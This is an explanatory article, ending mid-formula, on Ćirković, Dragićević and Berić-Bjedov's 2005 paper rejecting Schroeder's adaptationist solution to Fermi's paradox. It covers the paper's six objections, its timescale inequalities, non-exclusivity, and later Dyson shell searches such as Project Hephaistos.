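# "Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox": the 2005 paper by Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov

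## Fermi's paradox and the idea that intelligence does not last

Fermi's paradox is that our Galaxy is old enough for other civilisations to have spread or built on a visible scale, yet we see no sign of them. In 2002 a book by Stephen Webb collected fifty proposed solutions, and Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Permanence* offered another. In the novel, technological species do arise, but natural selection preserves intelligence only while it is an advantage, so they eventually lose it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the biologists Ivana Dragićević and Tanja Berić-Bjedov, all researchers in Belgrade, argued against this idea at length in *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (2005).

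### An old and silent Galaxy

Fermi's paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was, meaning visitors from other stars. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, points out that a question is not yet a paradox and credits David Viewing with first stating the contradiction, in 1975. Critics have objected to the word "paradox" and to the use of Fermi's name, but the name is still in use.

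The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and about 13 billion years old. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the traces that alien technology might leave, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a ship could have made the crossing 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Exploring the disk star by star would take longer, with the estimates they cite ranging from 50 million to a billion years. Even at the slowest estimate, the Galaxy is old enough for this to have happened a dozen times. Crawford puts the average age of rocky planets at about 7 billion years, which would give the average civilisation a lead of some 2.5 billion years on ours.

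Vidal and colleagues stress that the paradox arises even if only one civilisation travels, especially if it sends out probes that mine each new system for material to build copies of themselves. This makes the paradox hard to solve, because an explanation that applies to most civilisations but leaves a few exceptions explains very little. Ćirković later set out a related rule, non-exclusivity, for judging solutions.

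Yet we know of no visitors to the Solar System, past or present, and astronomers have found no engineering on the scale of a star, such as a Dyson shell, a swarm of structures that would capture most of a star's light. Researchers disagree about how much this absence proves. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from it that we are alone, but Vidal and colleagues call that reasoning flawed because hardly anyone has searched systematically. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, doubt that there is anything to explain. They modelled the chance that we would have picked up a signal in our 65 years of listening. The median was below 0.42 over a wide range of assumptions, and below 0.06 if life elsewhere takes about as long as it did here to reach the point of interstellar signalling. But their model assumes that every civilisation stays on its own planet,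 so the result bears on the lack of radio signals and hardly at all on the lack of settlers, which was the subject of Fermi's question.

### What adaptationism claims

Schroeder's answer draws on a position in evolutionary biology that Ćirković, rather than Schroeder himself, called adaptationism. This is the view that most traits are adaptations, meaning that they exist because natural selection favoured them, and that selection alone can explain them. Ćirković and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote in 1993 that most phenotypic traits in most populations can be explained by "a model in which selection ...". A phenotypic trait is any observable feature of an organism's body or behaviour. The nonselective processes include chance shifts in the frequency of genes and the limits that embryonic development sets on possible forms. An adaptationist can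 admit that these occur, but holds that a biologist who ignores them will still explain most traits correctly, from the camouflage of insects to the two-component spray of the bombardier beetle.

That is a claim about nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such "empirical" adaptationism from "explanatory" adaptationism, the view that explaining adaptations is the central goal of evolutionary biology. Only the empirical kind is relevant to Fermi's paradox, because an opinion about what biologists should study implies nothing about what happens to species on other planets.

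### Why intelligence might stop paying

Schroeder's argument reached the scientific literature through *Permanence* (Ćirković 2005), an essay that took the novel's title and appeared in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* shortly before the joint paper. Both works quote the novel at length. In the novel, humans have travelled the Galaxy in faster-than-light ships, expecting to meet their equals or betters. They hold what Schroeder calls the providential view, that consciousness is a basic property of complex thinking beings and that evolution leads towards more of it. He traces this view to the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The humans instead find the remains of species whose consciousness did not last. Their astrobiologist reports that consciousness "appears to be a phase". No species in their records stayed self-aware for its entire history, and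 none rose to a state above self-awareness.

The argument starts from the familiar principle that selection maintains a trait only as long as its carriers leave more offspring than those that lack it. If the environment changes and the trait no longer gives that advantage, it disappears. Intelligence evolved as a way of coping with changeable surroundings, and it can be lost in the same way as horns or camouflage.

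Mexican cavefish, an example that neither Schroeder nor Ćirković and colleagues used, show how much energy an animal can save by losing a trait it no longer needs. The species has a sighted form in surface rivers and eyeless forms in caves, where permanent darkness makes eyes useless. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated how much energy the sighted form uses for its eyes and optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Together they accounted for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller in proportion to its body.

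Biologists do not agree that the saving is why the eyes disappeared. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, review two other explanations. Genes that reduce the eyes may also enlarge other senses, so selection for those senses reduces the eyes too. Or harmful mutations may accumulate in an unused organ without any selection. They think it most likely that selection and neutral mutation both contributed. This is awkward for a strict adaptationist but not for Schroeder's argument, since a useless trait decays by either route. The comparison is weak because darkness immediately makes eyes useless, while it is much less obvious what could make intelligence useless.

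On Schroeder's account, technology could remove the evolutionary advantage of intelligence. A species with tools alters its surroundings to suit itself, which weakens the selection pressures that produced its intelligence. Ćirković and colleagues describe this as a flattening of the fitness landscape, the picture in which biologists plot reproductive success as height above a plane of possible traits. Where the landscape is flat, more intelligent individuals leave no more descendants than less intelligent ones, and selection no longer removes mutations that reduce intelligence. The obvious reply is that selection would still favor intelligence as long as the species needs it to keep its machines running.

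Schroeder's answer to the reply is the most original part of his case. His character argues that consciousness exists to deal with unforeseen situations, and that a species no longer needs it for whatever it has truly mastered. Nobody thinks about how to walk, and throwing a spear, which must once have taken concentration, now takes almost none. If physics still requires thought, then we have not mastered it, and a species that had would find that "quantum mechanics becomes an instinct, the way ballistics already is for us". Such a species could eventually maintain its whole technical infrastructure without thinking.

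The passage conflates practised skills with instincts. A skill that becomes automatic through practice dies with the person who practised it, whereas an instinct is inherited, and the argument is about inheritance. A learned skill can gradually become instinctive through what biologists call the Baldwin effect. If selection favours those who learn the skill fastest, then over many generations less of it has to be learned. That works for throwing. It is far more doubtful that it could work for quantum mechanics, where the task itself changes within a lifetime, and Schroeder's character offers no mechanism.

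Ćirković's *Permanence* also supports the point with a suggestion by the palaeontologist David Raup. In a short paper for an astronautical congress in 1987, Raup speculated that animals on other planets might have evolved the ability to communicate by radio without intelligence, much as animals here evolved calls. Their transmissions would last as long as the species, whereas a civilisation's would be brief because cultures change. Most radio sources in the Galaxy might therefore be animals, and Raup wanted search programmes to allow for the possibility. Ćirković argues that if selection can produce radio, which we regard as a summit of technology, it is hard to name a feature of technical civilisation that it could not produce. This is thin evidence, since no known animal communicates by radio. It also fits poorly with a theory meant to explain why we detect no signals, because long-lived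 radio animals would make the Galaxy noisy.

Schroeder's character uses crocodiles to explain why the technology should disappear as well as the thinking. Humans could move into a swamp, with devices for living under water or pumps to keep the ground dry. But over thousands or millions of years, there will be uprisings, system failures, religious wars and mad bombers. As soon as something upsets the society that maintains the devices, the crocodiles take the swamp back, "because all they have to do to survive is swim and eat".

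This argument has force because the tool user needs a functioning society in every century, whereas the crocodile needs only its body. Suppose that the chance of a collapse in any one century is *p* and that the centuries are independent. The chance of getting through *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. With *p* at one in a thousand, a civilisation has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years without a collapse. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that *p* stays constant. A civilisation that kept lowering its risk could in principle last indefinitely, and one of the paper's objections starts from this possibility.

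Only the argument from crocodiles leads to a sky with no visible civilizations. The argument from mastery ends in a species that runs its machines by instinct, and such a species might be as visible from a distance as one that thinks. The two arguments are best combined. A species that had turned its engineering into instinct would have lost the ability to deal with the unforeseen, so it could not repair the first breakdown outside its repertoire. After that, only those descendants who could live without the machines would survive.

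### From bodies to tools and back

Ćirković and colleagues describe this as a cycle. A species begins in direct adaptation, living in its environment through its body and instincts. *Homo sapiens* spent most of its several hundred thousand years more or less in this state, on one planet. The species then moves quickly to technological adaptation, in which it lives by its tools and the society that maintains them, and can spread over many worlds. This state is less stable than direct adaptation, and over a much longer time the scattered populations revert, each on its own world. The reversion may pause, but the trend does not change.

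By the end of the cycle, the descendants are adapted to new worlds, and some of their inherited traits may imitate what their ancestors did with machines. An outside observer would see the original species as extinct and its remains as part of the general background of life in the Galaxy. The short technological phase would then account for most of the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever keeps lifeless matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation.

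In the novel, the builders of Dis, a civilisation some three billion years old, foresee this when they study earlier starfaring peoples and find that intelligence did not last in any of them. They try to escape, but on world after world, fitter offspring with no use for tools, culture or records replace them. The conscious species can always retake a planet easily, but given enough time it loses the planet again.

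Some consequences of the theory contradict what searchers for alien civilisations usually assume. Ćirković observes that a species that evolves faster also declines faster, so its early start does not give it longer to become powerful and conspicuous. The theory also implies that we should not expect minds far above our own, because an organism cannot be more than perfectly adapted to its environment, and no environment rewards anything beyond consciousness. Art, politics and the rest of culture can develop independently of genes, provided that they do not affect the species' fate in the long run.

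Ćirković and colleagues also notice that Schroeder's civilisations resemble the lineages described by orthogenesis, a rival of Darwin's theory that had followers until about 1950. Orthogenesis held that lineages develop along preset channels, and in one late version they pass through something like birth, maturity and old age. Culver and colleagues recount that some French biologists explained blind cave animals as members of lineages that had grown old. Schroeder's civilisations have the same kind of life cycle, although they are supposed to evolve by selection, which has no set endpoint. Ćirković and colleagues suspect that the mistake is to treat technology as something outside pressures can shape freely, when its own structure helps determine what happens next.

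### The essay and the paper

Ćirković's essay is the more favourable of his two treatments. He called the novel brilliant and its solution new, and asked for the solution to be seriously scrutinised. He also warned that promoting it as *the* solution would be a disservice to the field. Centauri Dreams' *A Novel Solution to Fermi's Paradox* (2005), a report on the essay for readers interested in interstellar flight, repeated that he was not endorsing it. The essay ends with a short passage on how unwelcome the idea is. During the Cold War, some astronomers had supposed that civilisations destroy themselves, which would at least make intelligence dangerous. In Schroeder's Galaxy, intelligence matters about as much as the colour of a butterfly's wings. Ćirković found it hard not to be revolted by this, but held that revulsion was not an argument against the idea.

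Two of his arguments were already in the essay, and both returned in the joint paper in nearly the same words. The first was that a civilisation that foresaw its decline could build safeguards in "concentric rings", each ready to take over when the previous one failed, and that nobody had shown such a system must eventually run out of safeguards. The second was that adaptationism explains mass extinctions poorly, because survival in them depends more on luck than on good genes.

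The paper appeared in the *Serbian Astronomical Journal*, which received it on 21 March 2005 and accepted it three weeks later. The authors thank Schroeder, among others, for discussions. They restate the adaptationist solution and then raise six objections: that culture and machines may take evolution beyond natural selection; that the solution assumes an unproven limit on knowledge and complexity; that galactic-scale catastrophes shape the history of life in ways adaptation cannot explain; that the times needed for rise and decline may not fit the ages of the planets; that vanished civilisations should have left durable works behind; and that one cannot treat intelligence as a regular product of selection on Earth and as a fluke everywhere else.

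Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov write, "None of these arguments are decisive", and add that decisive arguments should not be expected in such a young and uncertain field. Their case rests on all six arguments together. They accept that adaptationism undoubtedly plays some role in the evolution of life across the Galaxy, but conclude that it does not answer Fermi's question. They are more cautious in the abstract than in the title, calling the solution "ultimately quite unlikely".

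## Whether every civilisation would lose its intelligence

Schroeder's solution works only if practically every civilisation loses its intelligence, because a single one that kept it could have spread across the Galaxy. Ćirković and colleagues question this requirement in their first two objections, which are that natural selection may no longer shape a species that changes mainly through culture and machines, and that there may be no limit to what such a species can learn.

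### Evolution after biology

Postbiological evolution is change through culture and technology rather than genes. The historian of science Steven Dick argued in 2003 that if extraterrestrials are a natural outcome of cosmic evolution, their cultures may by now have produced "a postbiological universe in which machines are the predominant intelligence".

Ćirković and colleagues fit this idea into a scheme that the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach published in 2000. Knoll and Bambach divided the history of life into six "megatrajectories": the path from the origin of life to the last common ancestor of all life today, the diversification of bacteria and similar cells, the diversification of single-celled organisms with a nucleus, the rise of multicellular bodies, the invasion of the land, and the appearance of intelligence and technology. Each stage requires the complexity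 reached in the one before and gives life new ways to use its surroundings. Postbiological evolution may be a seventh. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that artificial intelligence at least equal to biological intelligence could trigger it, together with comparably important inventions, such as assembling materials molecule by molecule or drawing matter off stars.

Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov argue that expecting natural selection to rule the distant future is an inductive fallacy, because it assumes that evolution must continue to work as it has so far. They argue that culture already evolves in a non-Darwinian way. In Darwin's theory, variation is isotropic, meaning that mutations arise in all directions regardless of what the organism needs, and only selection gives the process a direction. Cultural change is different because inventors try to solve particular problems and pupils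 inherit what their teachers learned.

The charge of fallacy is only partly fair. Selection operates wherever things copy themselves, the copies inherit small differences, and some variants leave more copies than others. Self-reproducing machines could meet those conditions just as bacteria do. The forecast of a postbiological future is also an induction, since it extends Earth's recent technological growth into the far future.

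Still, the objection suggests two ways a civilisation might escape. Culture can change within years, while selection on genes needs many generations, so a species could notice its decline and respond before the decline had gone far. Machines that checked every copy of their own design for errors would also leave selection very little variation to work on. But we might not see a civilisation that escaped in either way. Ćirković and colleagues remark that territoriality and the drive to expand, which people usually attribute to biology, would lose their relevance after the transition. A postbiological civilisation might therefore be intelligent and stay at home, which would be a different solution to Fermi's paradox.

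As part of the same objection, Ćirković and colleagues compare Schroeder's civilisations with the lineages described by orthogenesis. Followers of that theory liked to cite sabre-toothed cats, whose teeth supposedly kept growing past the best size until they hampered feeding. To explain the resemblance, Ćirković and colleagues draw on the philosopher Marjorie Grene, who wrote in 1958 that the ruling passion of Darwinism was "the determination not to look at structure". They suggest that adaptationists overlook the structure of technology in the same way.

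The resemblance to orthogenesis is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. In orthogenesis, an internal programme carries a lineage to its end even against environmental pressure, whereas Schroeder's species decline because intelligence no longer gives them an advantage in their environment. There is also some tension within the paper, which lists orthogenesis among the ways complex living systems might evolve without selection. If culture might evolve that way, resembling orthogenesis is hardly a fault in Schroeder's account.

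Near the end of the paper, Ćirković and colleagues follow the Serbian biologist Nikola Tucić in distinguishing an adaptation, which is a particular trait, from adaptability, which is the capacity to stay adapted as conditions vary. If intelligence is adaptability, they say, it should not be classed with other traits. Intelligence is useful in any environment that keeps changing, whereas horns suit one way of life and become a burden in another.

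Schroeder's character also holds that consciousness exists to deal with the unforeseen, but he claims that technology can remove the unforeseen for so long that this capacity decays. However, the collapse that is supposed to finish off a technological species is itself unforeseen, so individuals who can still think would then have the greatest advantage over those who cannot. Reversion can therefore happen only if intelligence fades during the comfortable period, before the machines fail, because an earlier failure would bring back selection for intelligence.

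### Rings of safeguards

Even if selection keeps working against intelligence, a civilisation that understood the danger could take precautions. Ćirković first proposed his "concentric rings" of safeguards in response to an episode in Schroeder's novel in which humans, disappointed at finding no conscious equals, set up a Panspermia Institute to guide promising species towards consciousness. He observed that such deliberate engineering runs against the assumptions of adaptationism. The joint paper adds that intention brings something qualitatively new into evolution. Each ring of safeguards will fail sooner or later, but the whole system might hold if it were vast enough and its builders never stopped extending it.

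Whether every civilisation would lose its intelligence depends on how the risk of reversion changes over time, as some invented numbers illustrate. Let *H*(*t*) be the risk added up from the start to time *t*. The chance that a civilisation is still intelligent at that time is e<sup>−*H*(*t*)</sup>. At a constant risk of 1% per million years, *H* reaches 10 after a billion years, and the chance of still being intelligent is about 0.005%. If the risk instead starts at 1% per million years and falls smoothly, halving every 100 million years, *H* never rises above 1.44, and about 24% of civilisations stay intelligent indefinitely. In an intermediate case, the risk also halves in the first 100 million years, but the next halving takes 200 million years, the one after that 400 million, and so on.

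| Risk of reversion, starting at 1% per million years | Still intelligent after 1 Gyr | Still intelligent after 10 Gyr |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005% | practically none |
| Falling, with each halving slower than the last | 9% | 1% |
| Halving every 100 million years | 24% | 24% |

The safeguards argument therefore works only if the risk falls over time, and a civilisation can last for ever only if the risk falls fast. A slow fall would be enough for Fermi's paradox to remain, because the Galaxy is only about 13 Gyr old and 1% of a large number of civilisations is still many.

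Rings of safeguards could make the risk fall that fast, even if they were unreliable and rarely added. A ring that fails half the times it is needed halves the risk, so a civilisation would have to add only one such ring every 100 million years. This assumes that the rings fail independently. Schroeder could answer that if a species is slowly losing its ability to think, every safeguard that depends on somebody understanding it weakens at the same time. Automatic safeguards avoid that problem, but they can deal only with the failures that their designers foresaw. In the novel, the builders of Dis see the danger coming and fail anyway, but Schroeder chose that outcome, so it isn't evidence that real civilisations would fail.

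Ćirković and colleagues do not show that any civilisation would keep its intelligence; they say only that there is no proof against it. This claim is modest, but the theory they dispute requires almost every civilisation to lose its intelligence.

### A right wall of complexity

Their second objection concerns the limits of knowledge. Ćirković and colleagues borrow a metaphor popularised by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in which life has a "left wall" of minimal complexity. Bacteria are close to this wall, and nothing much simpler could be alive. They argue that the adaptationist solution also requires a fixed "right wall", a maximum complexity that no species can exceed. Advanced spacefaring species would be just short of it, with a finite number of things left to know and experience.

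They give several reasons to doubt that the right wall exists. Knoll and Bambach's stages suggest that life has repeatedly broken through its previous upper limit. In mathematics, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list can prove every arithmetical truth. Gregory Chaitin and others later extended the result, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that mathematical truth is inexhaustible. Cosmologists have also proposed a multiverse, an infinite set of domains of which the visible universe is a vanishingly small part. On this reasoning, there is an infinite amount to know, even though anyone's knowledge at a given time is finite.

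In a footnote, they anticipate the objection that only useful knowledge counts, and that this may well be finite. The position of every molecule in a volume of gas, for example, is information that nobody needs. They answer that usefulness depends on culture and circumstance, and that the burden of proof is on whoever claims there is a limit.

That answer ignores the adaptationist's standard, by which knowledge is useful if those who have it leave more descendants. This standard does not vary with a culture's tastes. An endless supply of mathematical truths does not show that more knowledge would always be useful in this sense. A species could prove new theorems for a billion years without gaining any advantage over neighbours who knew only basic arithmetic. The multiverse is even weaker support, because domains beyond our reach cannot affect anyone's survival here.

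The crocodile argument doesn't depend on knowledge having a limit either. It holds that a species which depends on its tools will sooner or later suffer a breakdown, and this can happen while physics is still unfinished. Schroeder's other argument, that a species stops thinking about whatever it has mastered, is weaker if knowledge has no limit, because the species would always have something left to think about, provided that it had a reason to go on.

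The objection is strongest against a different theory, which Ćirković had described in his essay as related to Schroeder's. He credited it to Vladimir Khlumov, who published it as a short story in 1987, and to the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov, who developed it scientifically. Khlumov is the pen name Lipunov uses for fiction. The theory does not involve natural selection. In it, intelligence is the activity of explaining things, and it ends when nothing is left to explain.

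Lipunov (1998) argues in *Simple Universe* that curiosity about a phenomenon vanishes almost as soon as we understand it. New applications of old laws are no substitute, in his view, so intelligence needs unexplained phenomena to survive. Human beings took only two or three thousand years to get from everyday experience to quantum mechanics and general relativity, and Lipunov concludes that the universe must be simple. In an infinitely complicated universe, nobody could understand any part without understanding the whole, so intelligence could never have started. Our theories instead nest, with Newton's mechanics contained in special relativity and special relativity in general relativity. But the simplicity that allows intelligence to arise also lets it run out of phenomena to explain within a few thousand years, and then, Lipunov writes, it "perishes".

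As Ćirković summarises Lipunov's theory, intelligence can work only on the empirical content of the world, so a finite world means a finite intelligence. Gödel's theorem does count against this, because mathematics would go on supplying unsolved problems after the last law of physics was known. Lipunov also gives no reason why a species that has run out of questions should die rather than be bored. His argument is circular too, since he infers that the universe is simple from the absence of supercivilisations, then uses that simplicity to explain their absence. In a later part of the same text, *Scientifically discovered God* (1998), he argued that the view of intelligence as a dead end was hardly tenable except in a small universe of finite age. He thought that understanding an infinitely complicated world would require a superintelligence, which he identified with God.

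Lipunov recognised that explaining Fermi's paradox requires a cause of "universal character", one that would affect every civilisation whatever its local conditions. He therefore set aside nuclear and biological war.

### How many exceptions the theory can bear

Writers on Fermi's paradox have turned that demand into a rule. In *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), a survey of the field, the physicist and novelist David Brin called it non-exclusiveness, meaning that civilisations will differ unless some mechanism forces them to be alike. A solution in which they all behave the same way must therefore include such a mechanism. In the "deadly probes" hypothesis, a single hostile civilisation releases self-copying machines that destroy every other civilisation soon after it discovers radio. One civilisation in 10,000 inclined to release such machines would be enough.

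Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, adopted the principle under the name non-exclusivity and defined it as a rule of causal parsimony, by which a solution is better the fewer independent local causes it needs. The nuclear destruction of one old civilisation explains nothing about the others. If all civilisations destroyed themselves soon after inventing nuclear weapons, that would explain the silence, but it would require a great many separate wars with the same result, on planets with unrelated politics. The "zoo" hypothesis, that everyone has agreed to leave us alone, has a similar defect because it presumes a uniform culture on a huge scale. A burst of radiation that sterilised much of the Galaxy would do well by this rule because it would be a single cause with many effects.

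The 2005 paper never uses the term. It comes close to the argument when it points out that safeguards might hold somewhere, but it does not say that Schroeder's solution needs too many separate causes. Ćirković did not say so in 2009 either. He classed the solution as a "rare mind" version of the hypothesis that planets like Earth are rare, and criticised it for the inductive fallacy and because traces of extinct civilisations are missing. He made the complaint about exclusivity only against other proposals, including self-destruction and permanent totalitarian rule.

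The theory has little room for exceptions. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 civilisations have arisen independently and that each has a 99.9% probability of reverting. The chance that none escapes is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. With 10,000 civilisations, it drops to about 0.005%, and each civilisation's probability of reverting would have to be above 99.99% to give even odds of a silent Galaxy.

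A defender can reply that selection acts in the same way everywhere. Reversion would then resemble ageing more than war. People die of many different causes, yet nobody thinks it a coincidence that everyone born in 1800 is dead. The earlier figures lend this reply some support. At a constant risk of 1% per million years, the chance that all of 1,000 civilisations have reverted after 1 Gyr is about 96%, even if each one reverts for its own reasons.

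But a law can hold everywhere and still produce different outcomes. If one civilisation in a hundred halves its risk every 100 million years while the rest stay at 1%, the chance that all 1,000 have reverted falls from 96% to about 9%. Whether the solution is exclusive therefore depends, like the safeguards argument, on whether any civilisation can steadily reduce its risk of reversion. If none can, selection is an excellent common cause, but if even a few can, Schroeder must also explain why none of them did.

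Non-exclusivity has itself been questioned as a standard. Ćirković admitted in 2009 that nobody had yet found a clearly non-exclusive solution that also met his other requirements. In *Criteria of Non-Exclusivity in Solution of Fermi Paradox*, Jevtić (2014) proposed a solution meant to be both non-exclusive and universal, which is that our concept of intelligence assumes a technological civilisation like our own and so misdirects the search. Costa-Leite (2022) restated the paradox in propositional logic, examined the consequences of combining several compatible hypotheses, and concluded that science cannot solve the paradox.

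The most direct challenge came in a 2020 review of Ćirković's 2018 book, *The Great Silence*. Its three authors argued that no plausible solution can satisfy all his requirements, so he should revise them. They found that each of 37 hypotheses from the book broke at least one of four rules: realism (taking our observations at face value), Copernicanism (denying that our place or time is special), gradualism (explaining the past by the slow processes we see today) and non-exclusivity.

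This result is less surprising than it sounds, because Ćirković's 2009 article lists the same four among the assumptions that, together with the age of the Galaxy and the absence of civilisations, produce the paradox. Unless the observations change, any solution has to give up one of those assumptions. Breaking a rule is therefore not enough reason to reject a solution, which should be judged by how much is lost in giving that rule up. Ćirković thought gradualism was the easiest to give up, since geologists had already discredited it.

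In their table, the reviewers list Schroeder's solution, like Lipunov's, as breaking only the rule of Copernicanism, so they found no fault with it on non-exclusivity. Ćirković had also classed it as un-Copernican in 2009, presumably because a Galaxy in which minds are rare makes our own existence exceptional. In his 2005 essay, he had presented it in nearly the opposite way, as Schroeder's proposal for the ultimate Copernican revolution, in which intelligence turns out to be common and unimportant.

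## Whether the timescales and the missing traces fit

Even if every civilisation eventually loses its intelligence, some should still have it, and others may have left large structures behind. Ćirković and colleagues argue that the timescales do not fit and that no such structures have been found. They also object that adaptationism cannot explain mass extinctions, which may be the reason the Galaxy is silent.

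### The ages of planets

Ćirković and colleagues take their dates from the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who calculated when planets like Earth could have formed in the Galaxy. By his estimate, the first formed about 9.3 Gyr ago, and their average age is 6.4 ± 0.9 Gyr. Earth is 4.56 Gyr old, so life on the average planet has a lead of about 1.8 Gyr, somewhat less than Crawford's newer estimate. Life appeared on Earth almost as soon as the planet was habitable, so Earth's history gives no reason to expect a late start elsewhere. Ćirković and colleagues estimate that settling the Galaxy, or building something visible from far away, would take about 0.01 Gyr, less than a hundredth of the average lead.

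The authors then try to work out how long reversion would have to take. With words in place of two arrows, their symbols are:

- *t*<sub>0</sub>, the present, counted from the formation of the Galaxy (about 12 Gyr);
- *t*<sub>planet</sub>, the date on the same clock when a given planet formed;
- *t*<sub>bio</sub>, the average time life needs to become complex enough for intelligence (3.8 Gyr on Earth);
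- *t*<sub>rise</sub>, the time a civilisation then takes to reach its height (at least 0.001 Gyr on Earth);
- *t*<sub>Fermi</sub>, the time needed to settle the Galaxy or build visible works (0.01 Gyr);
- *t*<sub>decline</sub>, the time that reversion takes.

If civilisations never declined, the sky would be silent only if none had yet had time to rise. The paper allows for decline by requiring, on every planet with life, that

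*t*<sub>planet</sub> + *t*<sub>bio</sub> + *t*<sub>rise</sub> + *t*<sub>Fermi</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*<sub>decline</sub>.

This is its inequality (2). Leaving out *t*<sub>Fermi</sub> as negligible and putting in a date for the earlier planets, the authors obtain inequality (3):

*t*<sub>bio</sub> + *t*<sub>rise</sub> + *t*<sub>decline</sub> ≥ 3.7 Gyr.

The number is wrong by the paper's own definitions. The present date minus the date of a planet's formation is the planet's age, so for the oldest planets the right-hand side should be 9.3 Gyr. Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov seem to have confused a planet's age with its date of formation, because they also give Earth's *t*<sub>planet</sub> as 4.5 Gyr, which is its age. Earth formed when the Galaxy was about 7.4 Gyr old. Subtracting 9.3 from the age of the Galaxy gives 2.7 with their figure of 12 Gyr, and 3.7 if the Galaxy is 13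 Gyr old, which may be how the printed number arose.

The argument still fails with the corrected number, because inequality (2) is the wrong condition. Moving *t*<sub>decline</sub> to the left-hand side shows that the inequality requires every civilisation to be still rising or declining today. On the oldest planets, if life took 3.8 Gyr to produce intelligence, rise and decline together would have to last at least 5.5 Gyr. But a civilisation that rose 4 Gyr ago and reverted within ten million years would violate the inequality, even though it would be silent now. Faster decline makes the condition harder to meet, although fast decline is what would keep the sky quiet.

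A better test, which is not in the paper, is to estimate how many civilisations should be visible at any one time. Suppose 1,000 of them arose at random times over the last 5 billion years, or one every 5 million years on average. If each is visible for 10 million years, about two should be visible now.

| Each civilisation is visible for | Average number visible now | Chance that none is visible |
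|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 million years | 2 | 14% |
| 100 million years | 20 | about 1 in 500 million |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the timescales can fit. Schroeder's solution works only if each civilisation is visible for at most a few million years, or less if there were more than 1,000 civilisations. Ćirković and colleagues expect a civilisation's technological height to last for millions of years, which is near the limit. The visible period also includes any time that a civilisation's works can still be seen after its descendants stop using them. If those works last for a billion years, the solution fails.

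### Whether a Dyson shell outlasts its builders

Ćirković and colleagues think that such works would last. They quote the Roman poet Lucretius, who asked why, if the world had always existed, no "eternal monuments" recorded deeds older than the Trojan War. Archaeology is possible because cultures leave records that outlast them, and the authors expect this to hold even more strongly for advanced civilisations. Their main example is the Dyson shell, which they compare to the Pyramids. They expect it to outlive its creators by a very long time because little in space would wear it down. Early searches had found none near the Sun. The authors conclude that the transition from toolmaking to direct adaptation would have to be much sharper than adaptationism allows.

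Astronomers have since searched far more widely. A Dyson shell would absorb starlight and re-emit it as infrared, so its star would look too bright at long wavelengths. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), the first paper of a search led from Uppsala, set limits on how common such stars could be. Of about 270,000 stars within 330 light years, fewer than 2 in 100,000 could have a nearly complete shell at around room temperature. For some 290 million stars within 16,000 light years, the limit is much weaker, at 8 in 10,000, which allows about 230,000 shells.

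Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos II*, identified seven candidates among 5 million stars. All seven are M dwarfs, which are small and cool and account for most stars in the Galaxy, and their excess infrared is consistent with partial shells. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos III*, added three more candidates and found that the stars were otherwise ordinary. The stars' spectra showed no sign of youth, which counts against the usual natural explanation, a dust disk around a young star.

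The infrared data came from the WISE space telescope, whose images are so blurred at these wavelengths that a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star looks like part of the star. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven stars, A, B and G. They examined the source near G more closely in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) and found that it was the active core of a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

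Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos IV*, settled two further cases with the James Webb Space Telescope. They found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each of candidates D and E. Star D supplies about 80% of the light at a wavelength of 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15 micrometres, where the galaxy outshines it. A shell around the star would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small to produce the second source.

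For the other candidates, the best evidence comes from older images. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong signs of a background galaxy for B and C, suggestive signs for A, ambiguous signs for F, H and J, and no clear sign for I. But they had also put D among the weakest cases, and Webb observations revealed a galaxy there, so the lack of a clear sign for I is only weak evidence against a galaxy there.

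No candidate has turned out to be a Dyson shell. This is strong evidence against shells being common, but rare ones could easily have been missed. If 1,000 civilisations had each left one intact shell among the Galaxy's 100 billion or so stars, a sample of 5 million stars would have only about a 5% chance of including any. The missing shells are a problem for Schroeder mainly if his starfaring species enclosed many of the stars they reached.

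There is a more direct reply to the comparison with the Pyramids. A Dyson shell is a swarm of separate objects on separate orbits, and Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated what happens when nobody steers them. Once orbits cross, objects collide at many kilometres per second, and each collision releases fragments that destroy others. Engineers fear the same chain reaction among satellites around Earth. For a thick swarm on random orbits, the average time before an object is hit is roughly

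*t*<sub>coll</sub> ≈ *t*<sub>orb</sub> / (2π*F*),

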